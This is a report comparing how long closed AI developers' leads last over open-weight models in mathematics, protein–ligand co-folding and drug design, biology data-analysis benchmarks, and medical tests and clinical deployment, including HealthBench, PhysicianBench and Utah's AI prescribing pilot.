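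No open-weight model is known to have done anything comparable to settling a conjecture that had been open for 47 years. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a two-day session in November in which one of the paper's authors used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, on an open research target about fast multiplication. The model produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, including bounds on how much computation an algorithm needs and rules about how a 17,926-step program runs. The theorems were useful, but all 21 were supporting results, and a person chose the tasks along the way.

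### What shortens and lengthens the lead

The Olympiad lead was short partly because developers can check mathematical work easily. During training, a program can compare numerical answers with known ones millions of times, and Lean can check formal proofs in the same way. DeepSeek showed that a model can also do much of the marking for ordinary written proofs. Each check gives the developer another training example without requiring laboratory experiments or patients.

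Mathematics also needs little private data. DeepSeek collected its problems from a public website, and its paper explains the training method well enough for others to try it.

Publishing a proof also reveals its ideas. OpenAI's write-up of the Unique Games proof was so hard to follow that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz compared it to the work of someone on psychedelics. Aaronson reports that within about three weeks, she and several colleagues, with help from GPT-6 Astra, understood it well enough for her to give two talks on it. Anyone can now use the method, including developers of open-weight models. Even a rumour of a proof can prompt others to publish sooner. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Computational complexity* describes three researchers who hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard that an AI proof was coming.

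A proof shows a competitor how to solve the problem, but not how to build a model that could have found the proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) found that only ten of OpenAI's 372 results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

Research results are also harder to check than contest solutions. Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, even though OpenAI had good reason to supply one for each. Someone has to read the arguments for the rest, and First Proof needed thirty experts for ten problems. A developer without a model that can translate research proofs into Lean, or mark them reliably, gets far less of the automatic feedback that helped DeepSeek at Olympiad level. This may be why the lag is about four months for contest problems and longer for research. The difference could shrink if models get better at translating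 proofs.

Spending more on computing power helps, but only up to a point. In First Proof's October round, ProofCouncil spent $1,888 to solve nine problems and GPT-6 Astra spent $36 to solve seven, so ProofCouncil spent about fifty times as much to solve two more. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that in the previous round the software cost about $350 a problem and solved six of the nine problems analysed, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 and solved four. Humanize spent about $2,000 and solved none, so spending more did not make up for using a weaker model.

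OpenAI's October results also support this. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Many companies and some universities could afford that, but they couldn't get the model. Cost is a bigger obstacle when a problem needs a large team of agents, as the proof with 10,000 agents apparently did. Aaronson wrote that it used millions of dollars' worth of computing on a single question.

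Keeping the model private may lengthen the lead most. When OpenAI published the 372 results, Aaronson expected that customers might get the model within a couple of months, if the company's safety board agreed. Until then, competitors could not query it or train on its outputs, and First Proof could test only the weaker GPT-6 Astra. First Proof's comparison therefore understates how far competitors lagged behind OpenAI's best model for mathematics in October. A company can also withhold results. Aaronson noticed that cryptography was missing from OpenAI's list, and heard that AI companies had begun quietly testing whether their newest models could break important codes.

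## How long does a lead in biology and drug design last?

Open copies of closed biology models have arrived nearly as fast as they did in mathematics, but they have taken much longer to match the originals. Within about six months of AlphaFold 3's release in May 2024, outside teams had published models that they described as equally accurate. Independent tests did not find that open models matched AlphaFold 3 until 2026. Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE on 10 February 2026, and no open model had matched it by that autumn.

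Part of the reason is that a computer can't check a molecule's predicted structure the way Lean checks a proof. Somebody has to determine the real structure in a laboratory.

### What a co-folding model does

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. A co-folding model predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. The user enters the protein's amino acid sequence and a line of text describing the atoms and bonds of the ligand, the small molecule that binds to the protein. The model returns a position for every atom.

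*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes two stages that the leading models share. The first is a large network, the trunk, which builds a table *H* with *D* numbers for every pair of tokens, or *N* × *N* × *D* numbers for *N* tokens. A token is usually one amino acid of the protein or one atom of the ligand. The trunk also takes as input the sequences of related proteins, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.

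A smaller diffusion module then starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them, step by step, towards a structure that fits the table:

*H* = Trunk(input), structure ~ Diffusion(· | *H*).

Because the start is random, each run can produce a different structure. Users therefore run the model several times and keep the prediction with the highest confidence score, which the model also computes.

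Chemists who know how a molecule sits in a protein have a better idea of which atoms to change. They also want to know its binding affinity, or how tightly it holds on. The standard way to calculate this is free-energy perturbation (FEP), which simulates the physics of the molecules. FEP needs expert set-up and many hours of computing per prediction, according to *STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026). Buntz (2025) reported in *Open-source Boltz-2 can speed binding-affinity predictions 1,000-fold* that FEP often cost more than $100 a molecule, and that the open model Boltz-2 predicts affinity in about 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Chemists now have catalogues of trillions of candidate molecules, so the number they can consider depends largely on speed.

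Researchers score predictions against structures determined in the laboratory. For two proteins, such as an antibody and its target, the usual score is DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1. A prediction above 0.23 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is high quality. A ligand prediction usually counts as a success if it is within two ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of the true position. Some tests also require the contacts with the protein to be right.

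### AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions

Companies had a strong reason to want their own version of AlphaFold 3 because DeepMind barred commercial use. While DeepMind withheld the code, it published a long description of the method that companies could follow to build one.

*How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions been validated?*, a guide from Europe's main bioinformatics institute, EMBL-EBI, covers early reproductions of the model. PaddleHelix, a team at the Chinese company Baidu, released HelixFold3 in 2024 and claimed accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. A later study ran free energy perturbation (FEP) calculations on structures predicted by HelixFold3, and the results were about as accurate as those from experimental structures.

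The start-up Chai Discovery published its paper on Chai-1 in October 2024, five months after AlphaFold 3. On PoseBusters, a standard set of protein–ligand structures, Chai-1 placed 77% of ligands correctly and AlphaFold 3 placed 76%. When the testers also gave Chai-1 the shape of the protein without its ligand, it placed 81% correctly.

Boltz-1 followed in November 2024, according to LabCritics' *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1 and the Boltz API*. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues released its weights, code and training data under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them for any purpose, including commercially. In *Boltz-1*, they called it the first fully commercially accessible open-source model to reach AlphaFold 3's reported level of performance. They said Chai-1 was then under an exclusive commercial licence.

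A team of PhD students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built Boltz-1 in four months, according to Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*. Their lab had only a handful of graphics processors (GPUs), so they borrowed computing power from the US Department of Energy and the drug company Genesis Therapeutics. They needed about a quarter of the computing time that AlphaFold 3 had taken.

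However, the evidence that Boltz-1 equalled AlphaFold 3 was indirect. The students had asked DeepMind for the AlphaFold 3 weights but had not received them when they wrote the paper, so they compared Boltz-1 with Chai-1. The two models performed about equally well on 520 recent structures and on 72 from a prediction contest. Boltz-1 also made some odd mistakes, such as placing two identical protein chains almost exactly on top of each other.

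FoldBench compared the models directly, excluding targets that closely resembled their training data. AlphaFold 3 placed 64.9% of ligands correctly, nearly ten percentage points more than the runner-up, Boltz-1. It also did best on antibodies, although it failed on more than half of them.

In January 2025, eight months after AlphaFold 3 came out, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published its paper on Protenix, another open reproduction. *Open-source AI model can predict small-molecule binding affinity* (Breindl, 2025) reports that the Boltz team released Boltz-2 on 6 June 2025. Boltz-2 kept the MIT licence, and EMBL-EBI judged it still a little behind AlphaFold 3, particularly on antibodies.

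OpenFold3 launched on 28 October 2025, more than 17 months after AlphaFold 3. Companies may use it commercially, and the consortium behind it released its training data. It came later than the others and, at least in its preview version, was less accurate. On a 2026 antibody test, it got 21.9% of interfaces right, against 50.0% for a newer version of Protenix. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, the structural biologist Stephanie Wankowicz said that teams reproducing AlphaFold 3 "have gotten close, but not super precise". Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, blamed the gap on small technical settings that DeepMind's developers knew about but had not written down.

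Jang and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and three open models on the same FoldBench cases, so their results show roughly when open models caught up. Protenix-v1, described in a February 2026 paper, placed 62.7% of ligands correctly, compared with 61.2% for AlphaFold 3, but was still almost five percentage points behind on antibodies. ESMFold2, described in a June 2026 paper, tied with AlphaFold 3 on antibodies at 52.4% and was slightly ahead on ligands.

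These dates put the lag at about 21 months for ligands and 25 months for antibodies. Another open model may have caught up sooner, since Jang and colleagues tested only three. But Boltz-2's results and Wankowicz's remark make it unlikely that anyone had fully caught up within the first year.

For many drug companies, the six-month wait for Boltz-1 mattered more than the two years it took to fully match AlphaFold 3. They couldn't legally use AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, so Boltz-1, which was free but somewhat less accurate, was still a large improvement on what they had.

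### IsoDDE and OpenDDE

IsoDDE's reported gains are largest where AlphaFold 3 was weakest. The Runs N' Poses test sorts protein–ligand structures by how much they resemble the training data. In the least familiar group, IsoDDE got 50% right and AlphaFold 3 got 23.3%, according to *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* (2026). On 334 unfamiliar antibody structures, IsoDDE produced a high-quality prediction for 39%, AlphaFold 3 for 17% and Boltz-2 for 2%. When Isomorphic ran IsoDDE from 1,000 random starts and kept its top-ranked prediction, the 39% rose to 59%.

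Isomorphic scored affinity predictions by their correlation with measured values, where 1 is perfect. On a test set called FEP+ 4, IsoDDE scored 0.85 and the physics-based method, FEP, scored 0.78. On another set, OpenFE, they practically tied, with IsoDDE at 0.73 and FEP at 0.72. Unlike FEP, IsoDDE doesn't need an experimental structure of the protein to start from, so even a tie would save a lot of work.

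IsoDDE can also look for pockets, the places on a protein where a drug could bind. For 15 years, researchers believed the main way to drug a protein called cereblon was through the pocket that thalidomide binds. A 2026 experiment found another pocket, which is hidden until a molecule binds there. Isomorphic Labs reported that IsoDDE located both pockets from cereblon's sequence alone, but the experiment came first, so IsoDDE reproduced a known result.

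All these figures come from Isomorphic, and outsiders cannot run the model to check them. Isomorphic gave a cut-off date for its training data but did not describe the data. Pandit and colleagues left IsoDDE out of their comparison of affinity models because a higher score might only reflect different training data.

Aureka AI Research made OpenDDE (Open Drug Discovery Engine) public on 3 July 2026, according to *OpenDDE*, an entry in Toolome's directory of biology software. That was 143 days after Isomorphic's announcement. Aureka released the weights and code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

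*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the model, which has 655 million parameters. It differs from AlphaFold 3 mainly in its trunk, which stores 384 numbers for each pair of tokens instead of 128 and so needs about nine times as much computation. It also has an extra stage that splits each amino acid into its backbone and side chain before the diffusion module places the atoms.

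Aureka trained OpenDDE on public data: experimental structures, a public antibody collection, and structures predicted by earlier models. Training took six weeks on 400 GPUs and another week on 64 newer ones, or about 414,000 GPU-hours. If renting a GPU costs two dollars an hour, the total is roughly $830,000. Many drug companies could easily afford this, but few university labs could.

Aureka tested OpenDDE on 164 recently published antibody structures that did not closely resemble older ones. OpenDDE got 66.4% of the interfaces right, and ESMFold2, the next best open model, got 51.0%. Jang and colleagues, who had no part in building OpenDDE, ran nearly the same test and found a smaller but still clear lead, with 58.9% for OpenDDE, 48.7% for ESMFold2 and 47.7% for AlphaFold 3.

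Hua and colleagues say that OpenDDE reaches "IsoDDE-level" accuracy, but their own results suggest that it only comes close on antibodies. In their plot of antibody accuracy against the amount of computing used in training, OpenDDE was the most accurate model on the curve but was still below the line that marks IsoDDE. The curve also flattens as it approaches that line, so each further improvement would take more computing than the last.

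The gap looks wider in Jang and colleagues' results. The table compares each model with AlphaFold 3 because nobody outside Isomorphic has run IsoDDE and OpenDDE side by side.

| Test | IsoDDE and AlphaFold 3, as Isomorphic reported | OpenDDE and AlphaFold 3, as Jang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Antibodies (FoldBench) | 75.6% and 47.9% | 59.4% and 52.4% |
| Ligands (FoldBench) | 76.0% and 64.9% | 55.3% and 61.2% |
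| Least familiar ligands (Runs N' Poses) | 50% and 23.3% | 15.6% and 28.9% |

AlphaFold 3's scores differ between the columns partly because Jang and colleagues kept only the cases for which all four of their models produced a result. That choice cannot explain the whole gap between IsoDDE and OpenDDE. On antibodies, IsoDDE beat AlphaFold 3 by 28 points, while OpenDDE beat it by seven. (Aureka's own FoldBench figure for OpenDDE is higher, at 70.0%.) On ligands, OpenDDE did worse than a model more than two years older.

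Hua and colleagues do not claim that OpenDDE matches IsoDDE on ligands. They focused on how proteins bind to other proteins, and found that progress there did little to predict progress on ligands. They describe affinity prediction as future work. A company that makes antibodies could therefore use OpenDDE as a partial substitute for IsoDDE, but a company that makes pills could not.

Combining open models improves their predictions, but not enough to match IsoDDE. Jang and colleagues built SoupFold, which translates the pair tables of four models into a common form, averages them and passes the result to one model's diffusion module. The best versions scored 68.2% on FoldBench's antibodies, 67.7% on its ligands and 28.9% on the least familiar ligands, all below IsoDDE's scores. One of the four models is also AlphaFold 3, which companies can't use.

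In affinity prediction, the open model came first. Boltz-2 was the first co-folding model to predict affinity as well as structure, and IsoDDE was announced eight months later with better scores. SandboxAQ, a US company, has since added affinity prediction to OpenFold3 and released the result, *AQAffinity*, under the Apache 2.0 licence. In November 2026, Pandit and colleagues still listed IsoDDE as having the highest reported scores on several affinity tests.

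IsoDDE's February results had therefore gone unmatched by open models for at least seven months on unfamiliar ligands, when SoupFold came out, and nine months on affinity. Both lags are still growing, because no open model has yet reached the same scores. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it would continue to develop IsoDDE, so the version its chemists use is probably better than the one in the February report.

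Open developers have kept pace in some parts of the field. RFdiffusion3, from the University of Washington, designs new proteins atom by atom and runs about ten times as fast as its predecessor. The university released it as open-source software in December 2025, so nobody had to wait for an open equivalent.

### Does the lead depend on private data?

If IsoDDE's accuracy comes from better methods, competitors may find those methods too, as OpenDDE's developers have partly done. Competitors could stay behind for much longer if the accuracy depends on data that only Isomorphic has.

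Diego del Alamo, a computational structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, raised this doubt soon after the announcement. He pointed out that Isomorphic had made "extensive efforts to partner with industry" and might have gained access to private structures, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from those structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now leads the non-profit company Boltz, thought private data had not been essential. His own team was still getting gains from public data.

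Isomorphic's answers to *Nature* did not settle the question. Its president, Max Jaderberg, credited a combination of computing power, data and algorithms. He also said that other versions of IsoDDE, including some for work with partners, used different data sources from the version in the report. Another manager said that the company used public data, synthetic data and data that it would try to license.

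The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, took a firmer view. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) attributes IsoDDE's gains to "proprietary data and methods" and forecasts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary models. NTI's source for IsoDDE is Isomorphic's announcement, which doesn't mention private data, so NTI has no better evidence that such data explains the gains than del Alamo had.

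NTI's forecast has more support from what other companies are doing. Boltz has agreed to train models on Pfizer's private data, even though Boltz's leader thinks public data were enough to match IsoDDE. These positions are compatible because public data may be enough to do well on a public test, while Pfizer presumably cares more about how a model performs on the kinds of molecule it makes.

Private collections are also large compared with the public supply. Robin Röhm, the chief executive of Apheris, told Science News that only about 2% of public protein structures include a drug-like molecule. The five drug companies that fine-tuned OpenFold3 through Apheris each planned to contribute 4,000 to 8,000 protein–drug pairs, for a total of about 20,000. Colbert (2026) reported in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* that the OpenBind project released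 an open co-folding model in August 2026, together with 717 new ligand-bound structures. About 28 releases of that size would match the companies' planned contribution.

OpenDDE is the best evidence for Corso's view. With public data, a wider trunk and more computing power, it went from well behind IsoDDE on antibodies to fairly close. It could improve further without new data, because it often generates a correct structure but doesn't rank it first. On Aureka's new antibody test, the top-ranked prediction was right in 66.4% of cases, but at least one candidate was right in 80.1%. Running the model many more times raised the share of cases where the top-ranked prediction was high-quality only from about 35% to 38%. IsoDDE gained 20 points from extra runs on its own test, which suggests Isomorphic has a much better way of ranking candidates.

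*STORM* also shows that public data can still be used to improve models. Pandit and colleagues' model doesn't use three-dimensional structure. It combines 15 small networks, with about 20 million parameters in total, trained on 1.7 million public affinity measurements. It matched or beat Boltz-2 on several tests and ran more than 100,000 times as fast.

Ligands fit the private-data explanation better. Drug-like structures are scarce in public data, but drug companies have thousands of them, and open models trail IsoDDE most on unfamiliar ligands. However, OpenDDE's developers chose to concentrate on antibodies, so its poor ligand results may partly reflect a lack of effort. AlQuraishi, of the OpenFold3 project, took IsoDDE's success with unfamiliar ligands as a sign that Isomorphic had "done something pretty novel", which points to methods rather than data.

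Private data probably explain little of the lead on antibodies but may explain a good part of the lead on ligands. Running OpenFold3 on the least familiar ligands before and after the five companies' fine-tuning would be a fair test. If 20,000 private structures brought its score anywhere near 50%, Corso's view would look much weaker.

### General models on biology tests

General language models can't replace a co-folding model, but they can do much of the data analysis around one. Anthropic built BioMysteryBench to test this kind of analysis. Each problem gives the model real biological data with some of the labels removed, and the model must recover them. In one problem, it had to find which two genes the experimenters had suppressed, and in which samples. The model can write code, run standard software and search databases for up to four hours.

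The testing company Vals AI ran 30 models on the benchmark. These are some of the scores in Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), as of 5 November:

| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | 81.1% | $2.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 79.3% | $1.72 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 76.3% | $5.71 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 75.6% | $0.79 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 72.6% | $1.06 |
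| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 71.1% | $1.93 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 67.8% | $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | closed | 60.0% | $0.71 |

The best open-weight model is less than six points behind the best closed one and costs about a quarter as much to run. The published error counts imply 90 problems with three attempts at each, so the gap is about five problems. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because Vals AI marks an answer wrong if a developer's biology filter blocks it, and closed models are more likely to have such filters.

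Release dates allow a rough estimate of the lag. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, scored higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released about five months earlier in February 2026. Kimi K3 also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released after GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, so that lag was at most about three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is harder to estimate. It scores lower than GPT-6 Astra, which was already taking part in First Proof's October round, so the lag is at least a few days and probably longer.

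Three to five months is close to the general lag, and far shorter than the 21 months or more that open co-folding models took to match AlphaFold 3. Co-folding models get little help from progress elsewhere. General models learn to write code and analyse data from the same kinds of material in every field, so a developer that catches up in programming also gains much of this biological skill without extra work.

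These estimates leave out some of the strongest closed models. Vals AI does not list Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 8 April 2026 but withheld from general release. NTI reports that it solved 30% of the BioMysteryBench problems that a panel of experts could not. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Kimi K3 overall when announced, the lag at that level was at least three and a half months. Vals AI also does not list GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that OpenAI has offered to approved organisations since April. GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in another biology benchmark.

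SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, tests skills closer to the laboratory. Its Virology Capabilities Test covers the practical know-how that virologists usually pick up at the bench, and in its newer ABC-Bench, models carry out tasks as agents. SecureBio's public dashboard shows more than three years of scores for models from nine companies, and SecureBio reports that the leading models now do better than human experts. It also combines the scores into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Researchers could use the Bio Capabilities Index to calculate a biology lag directly comparable with Epoch's four months for general ability, but SecureBio does not give one in its announcement.

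## How long does a lead in medicine last?

A developer can lead in medicine with a model that scores higher than others on medical tests, or with a product that clinicians and patients are allowed to use and do use. Headlines about AI beating doctors are usually about test scores. Open-weight models have mostly matched closed models' scores within about six months. A lead in clinical use takes longer to build and to copy, because most of what it requires is not in the weights.

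### How HealthBench grades a conversation

OpenAI introduced HealthBench, the most widely used test of medical conversation, in May 2025 (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The model being tested has to write the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Most of the conversations are synthetic.

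Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a mistake. Another language model, originally GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score for one conversation is

score = (points for all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive points).

Suppose a list gives 10 points for sending the user to hospital, 5 for asking about other symptoms and −6 for suggesting a harmful dose. A reply that sends the user to hospital but also suggests a harmful dose scores (10 − 6) ÷ 15, or 27%. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

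HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. No model scored above 32 on it when it came out, and many scored zero. The table gives some of the best results since then, along with those of MedGemma, Google's open medical model. The last five rows come from *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the South Korean internet company NAVER. The team used a different grader, so those five scores can be compared only with each other.

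| Out by | Model | Weights | HealthBench Hard | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | closed | 31.6 | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | open | 30.0 | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | closed | 46.2 | Baichuan |
| September 2025 | Baichuan-M2 | open | 34.7 | Baichuan |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | closed | 42.0 | Baichuan |
| February 2026 | Baichuan-M3 | open | 44.4 | Baichuan |
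| May 2025 | MedGemma 27B | open | 21.8 | NAVER |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | closed | 42.3 | NAVER |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 36.1 | NAVER |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | open | 35.6 | NAVER |
| November 2026 | KMed-31B | built on open weights | 51.5 | NAVER |

The lag depends on the score level. OpenAI's o3 was the first closed model to score above 30. OpenAI ended that lead itself in August 2025, 111 days after o3's release, by publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 30.0. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), from the Chinese company Baichuan, reported 34.7 about a month after GPT-5 had passed that level. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reported 44.4 in February 2026, still slightly below the 46.2 that GPT-5 had scored six months earlier.

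GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5, so the closed score that open developers were trying to match had stopped rising. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found similar declines on 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, where Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Kimi K3 each scored lower than an older model from the same company. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, 62.7%, in a statistical tie with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, so closed models had no measurable lead on those conversations.

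### Why the scores are easy to catch

Developers can train directly for this kind of test. NAVER's team started with Gemma-4-31B-IT, a general open-weight model from Google. They simulated tens of thousands of consultations based on the objectives of the Korean medical licensing exam, and used Kimi K3 to write reference answers and lists of criteria. They then trained Gemma on the simulated conversations, using another copy of Gemma to grade its replies against such criteria. The team trained other copies on exam questions and diagnosis, then combined the trained copies into one model.

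The training raised Gemma's score on HealthBench Hard from 23.8 to 51.5, higher than any closed model the team tested. But its score on clinical cases published in *JAMA* stayed at 78%, while the closed models scored 88% or 89%. The model had learned to give answers that score well on physicians' criteria, without getting better at diagnosing patients or deciding what to do next.

Longer answers also tend to meet more criteria, and the HealthBench Hard figures above are not adjusted for length. Scores also depend on the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort and graded the answers with Gemma. The HealthBench Hard score was 11.6 points higher than OpenAI's published score for the same setting. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between open and closed models in the table, so the estimated lags are rough even where the release dates are exact.

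General models can quickly overtake a medical one. In NAVER's tests, MedGemma 27B scored lower than the general-purpose Gemma model that KMed-31B started from. *MedPsy* (2026) describes a medical model that beat MedGemma 27B on HealthBench at one-sixteenth its size.

### Newer tests

HealthBench no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a review of 388 medical benchmarks, dropped it because the scores of eight very different models had a standard deviation of four points or less. Exam questions have the same problem. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that in September 2026 a model from the medical search company OpenEvidence got every question right on MedQA, a set modelled on the US licensing exam.

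Models still have plenty of room to improve on PhysicianBench, one of the tests that *InclusionMed* kept. It gives the model 100 cases in a simulated hospital record system. For each case, the model has to find the relevant information, make the clinical decision, enter any orders and write up what it did. The cases contain 670 checkpoints in total, and the model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

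| Model | Weights | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 46% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 33% |

Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and the DeepSeek version tested is dated 17 October. DeepSeek therefore reached its level at least 46 days after a closed model did. The lag was probably longer, because *InclusionMed* did not test older closed models, such as Claude Opus 5, that may have reached that level earlier. Each model tried each case only once, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

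Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra each failed 15% of the checkpoints for clinical reasoning, but Kimi K3 failed 34% of those for documentation, compared with 11% for GPT-6 Astra. A hospital might be able to fix some of Kimi K3's documentation failures with better software around the model.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) is harder still. Under its strictest rule, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 both passed 23.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra passed only 24.3%. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and Kimi K2.6 was out by June, so Kimi K2.6 lagged by less than four months. In June, *MedBench v5* (2026) also found Kimi K2.6 level with the best closed models on many tasks. But the other open-weight models on *KlinikeBench* passed between 3.9% and 8.1% of cases, so perhaps only one developer offers an open-weight model that matches the best closed one.

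Closed models have a clearer lead on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that doctors wrote while testing a chatbot for clinicians. In NAVER's tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 69.2 and the best general open-weight model scored 52.9. *InclusionMed*, which does adjust for length, sorted the questions into six kinds of medical expertise and found the widest spread of scores in safety and ethics. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5 there, Kimi K3.1 Pro 36.4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 21.0. Safety and ethics questions are especially important for a hospital choosing a model.

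Across these tests, one to six months is a fair estimate of the lag in medical scores. The lag is more likely to be near six months for the work that clinicians do.

### What a clinic needs besides the weights

Software around a model can improve its score more than a new version of the model does. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5 scored 46.2 and GPT-5.4, released about seven months later, scored 48.1. Inside OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

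But this software is easy to copy. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system that an outside team built using Gemini 3.1 Pro, without access to the model's weights. The system scored 61.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 43.8 on its own.

The other things a clinic needs are harder to copy. A model's weights do not include patients' medical histories, so somebody has to connect the model to the hospital's records and give it permission to read them and perhaps write in them. PhysicianBench uses a standard record format in an isolated system, while a real hospital has its own software, user accounts and habits. Somebody has to repeat at least part of the work for each new hospital.

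Regulators and hospitals also want evidence about the particular product and its intended use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears a medical device for a stated purpose, and a company that changes the device substantially may need a new clearance. If someone else downloads the same weights and builds another product, the first company's clearance does not cover it.

Someone must also take responsibility for a model's mistakes. Many open models use the MIT or Apache licence, both of which disclaim liability for harm. A hospital that uses such a model must find its own insurance or buy from a company that will accept some of the risk. It might still prefer the open model because it can keep patient data in-house.

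### Tests with patients and clinicians

Trials with people are slow, and the models they test are often old by the time the results appear. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o to check their notes and decisions and warn them of possible errors. Independent physicians reviewed the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

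GPT-4o was 14 months old when the results came out in July 2025. The following month, anyone could download gpt-oss-120b, which scored 57.6 on the full HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for GPT-4o. A clinic that wanted evidence from real patients still had better reason to choose GPT-4o. To get similar results, the clinic would also have needed a rollout like Penda's, since the researchers attributed the results partly to fitting the tool into clinicians' work and encouraging them to use it.

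In a randomised study, members of the public using language models identified medical conditions far less often than the models did alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three models, GPT-4o or the open-weight Llama 3 and Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

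With both the open and closed models, people left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion when the model made it. A developer that fixes this by testing with users would gain an advantage that a rival could not get just by matching its exam scores.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing whether an AI can prescribe without a doctor's visit. On 5 October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

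| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | approves every prescription before it is issued |
| 101 to 500 | reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| from 501 | checks a sample each week |

Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions without a doctor lasts a year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a little over three months after Kimi K3. At that pace, it would release three more versions before the pilot ends in October 2027. If the general lag between closed and open-weight models stays at about four months, an open-weight model will match the best closed model of October 2026 by February 2027, eight months before the pilot ends.

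A year is a long time for permission to treat one common and rarely dangerous condition in one state, and it leaves out the time Nolla spent preparing and getting approval. More serious conditions would presumably need more patients and longer follow-up. But Utah defines the stages by number of patients rather than months, so a popular service could get through the first 500 quickly. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month, which may help it attract patients.

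Approval does not give Nolla a monopoly. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added two other pilots at the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy care plans. A competitor could apply with a product built on an open-weight model, but it would need its own approval and patients.

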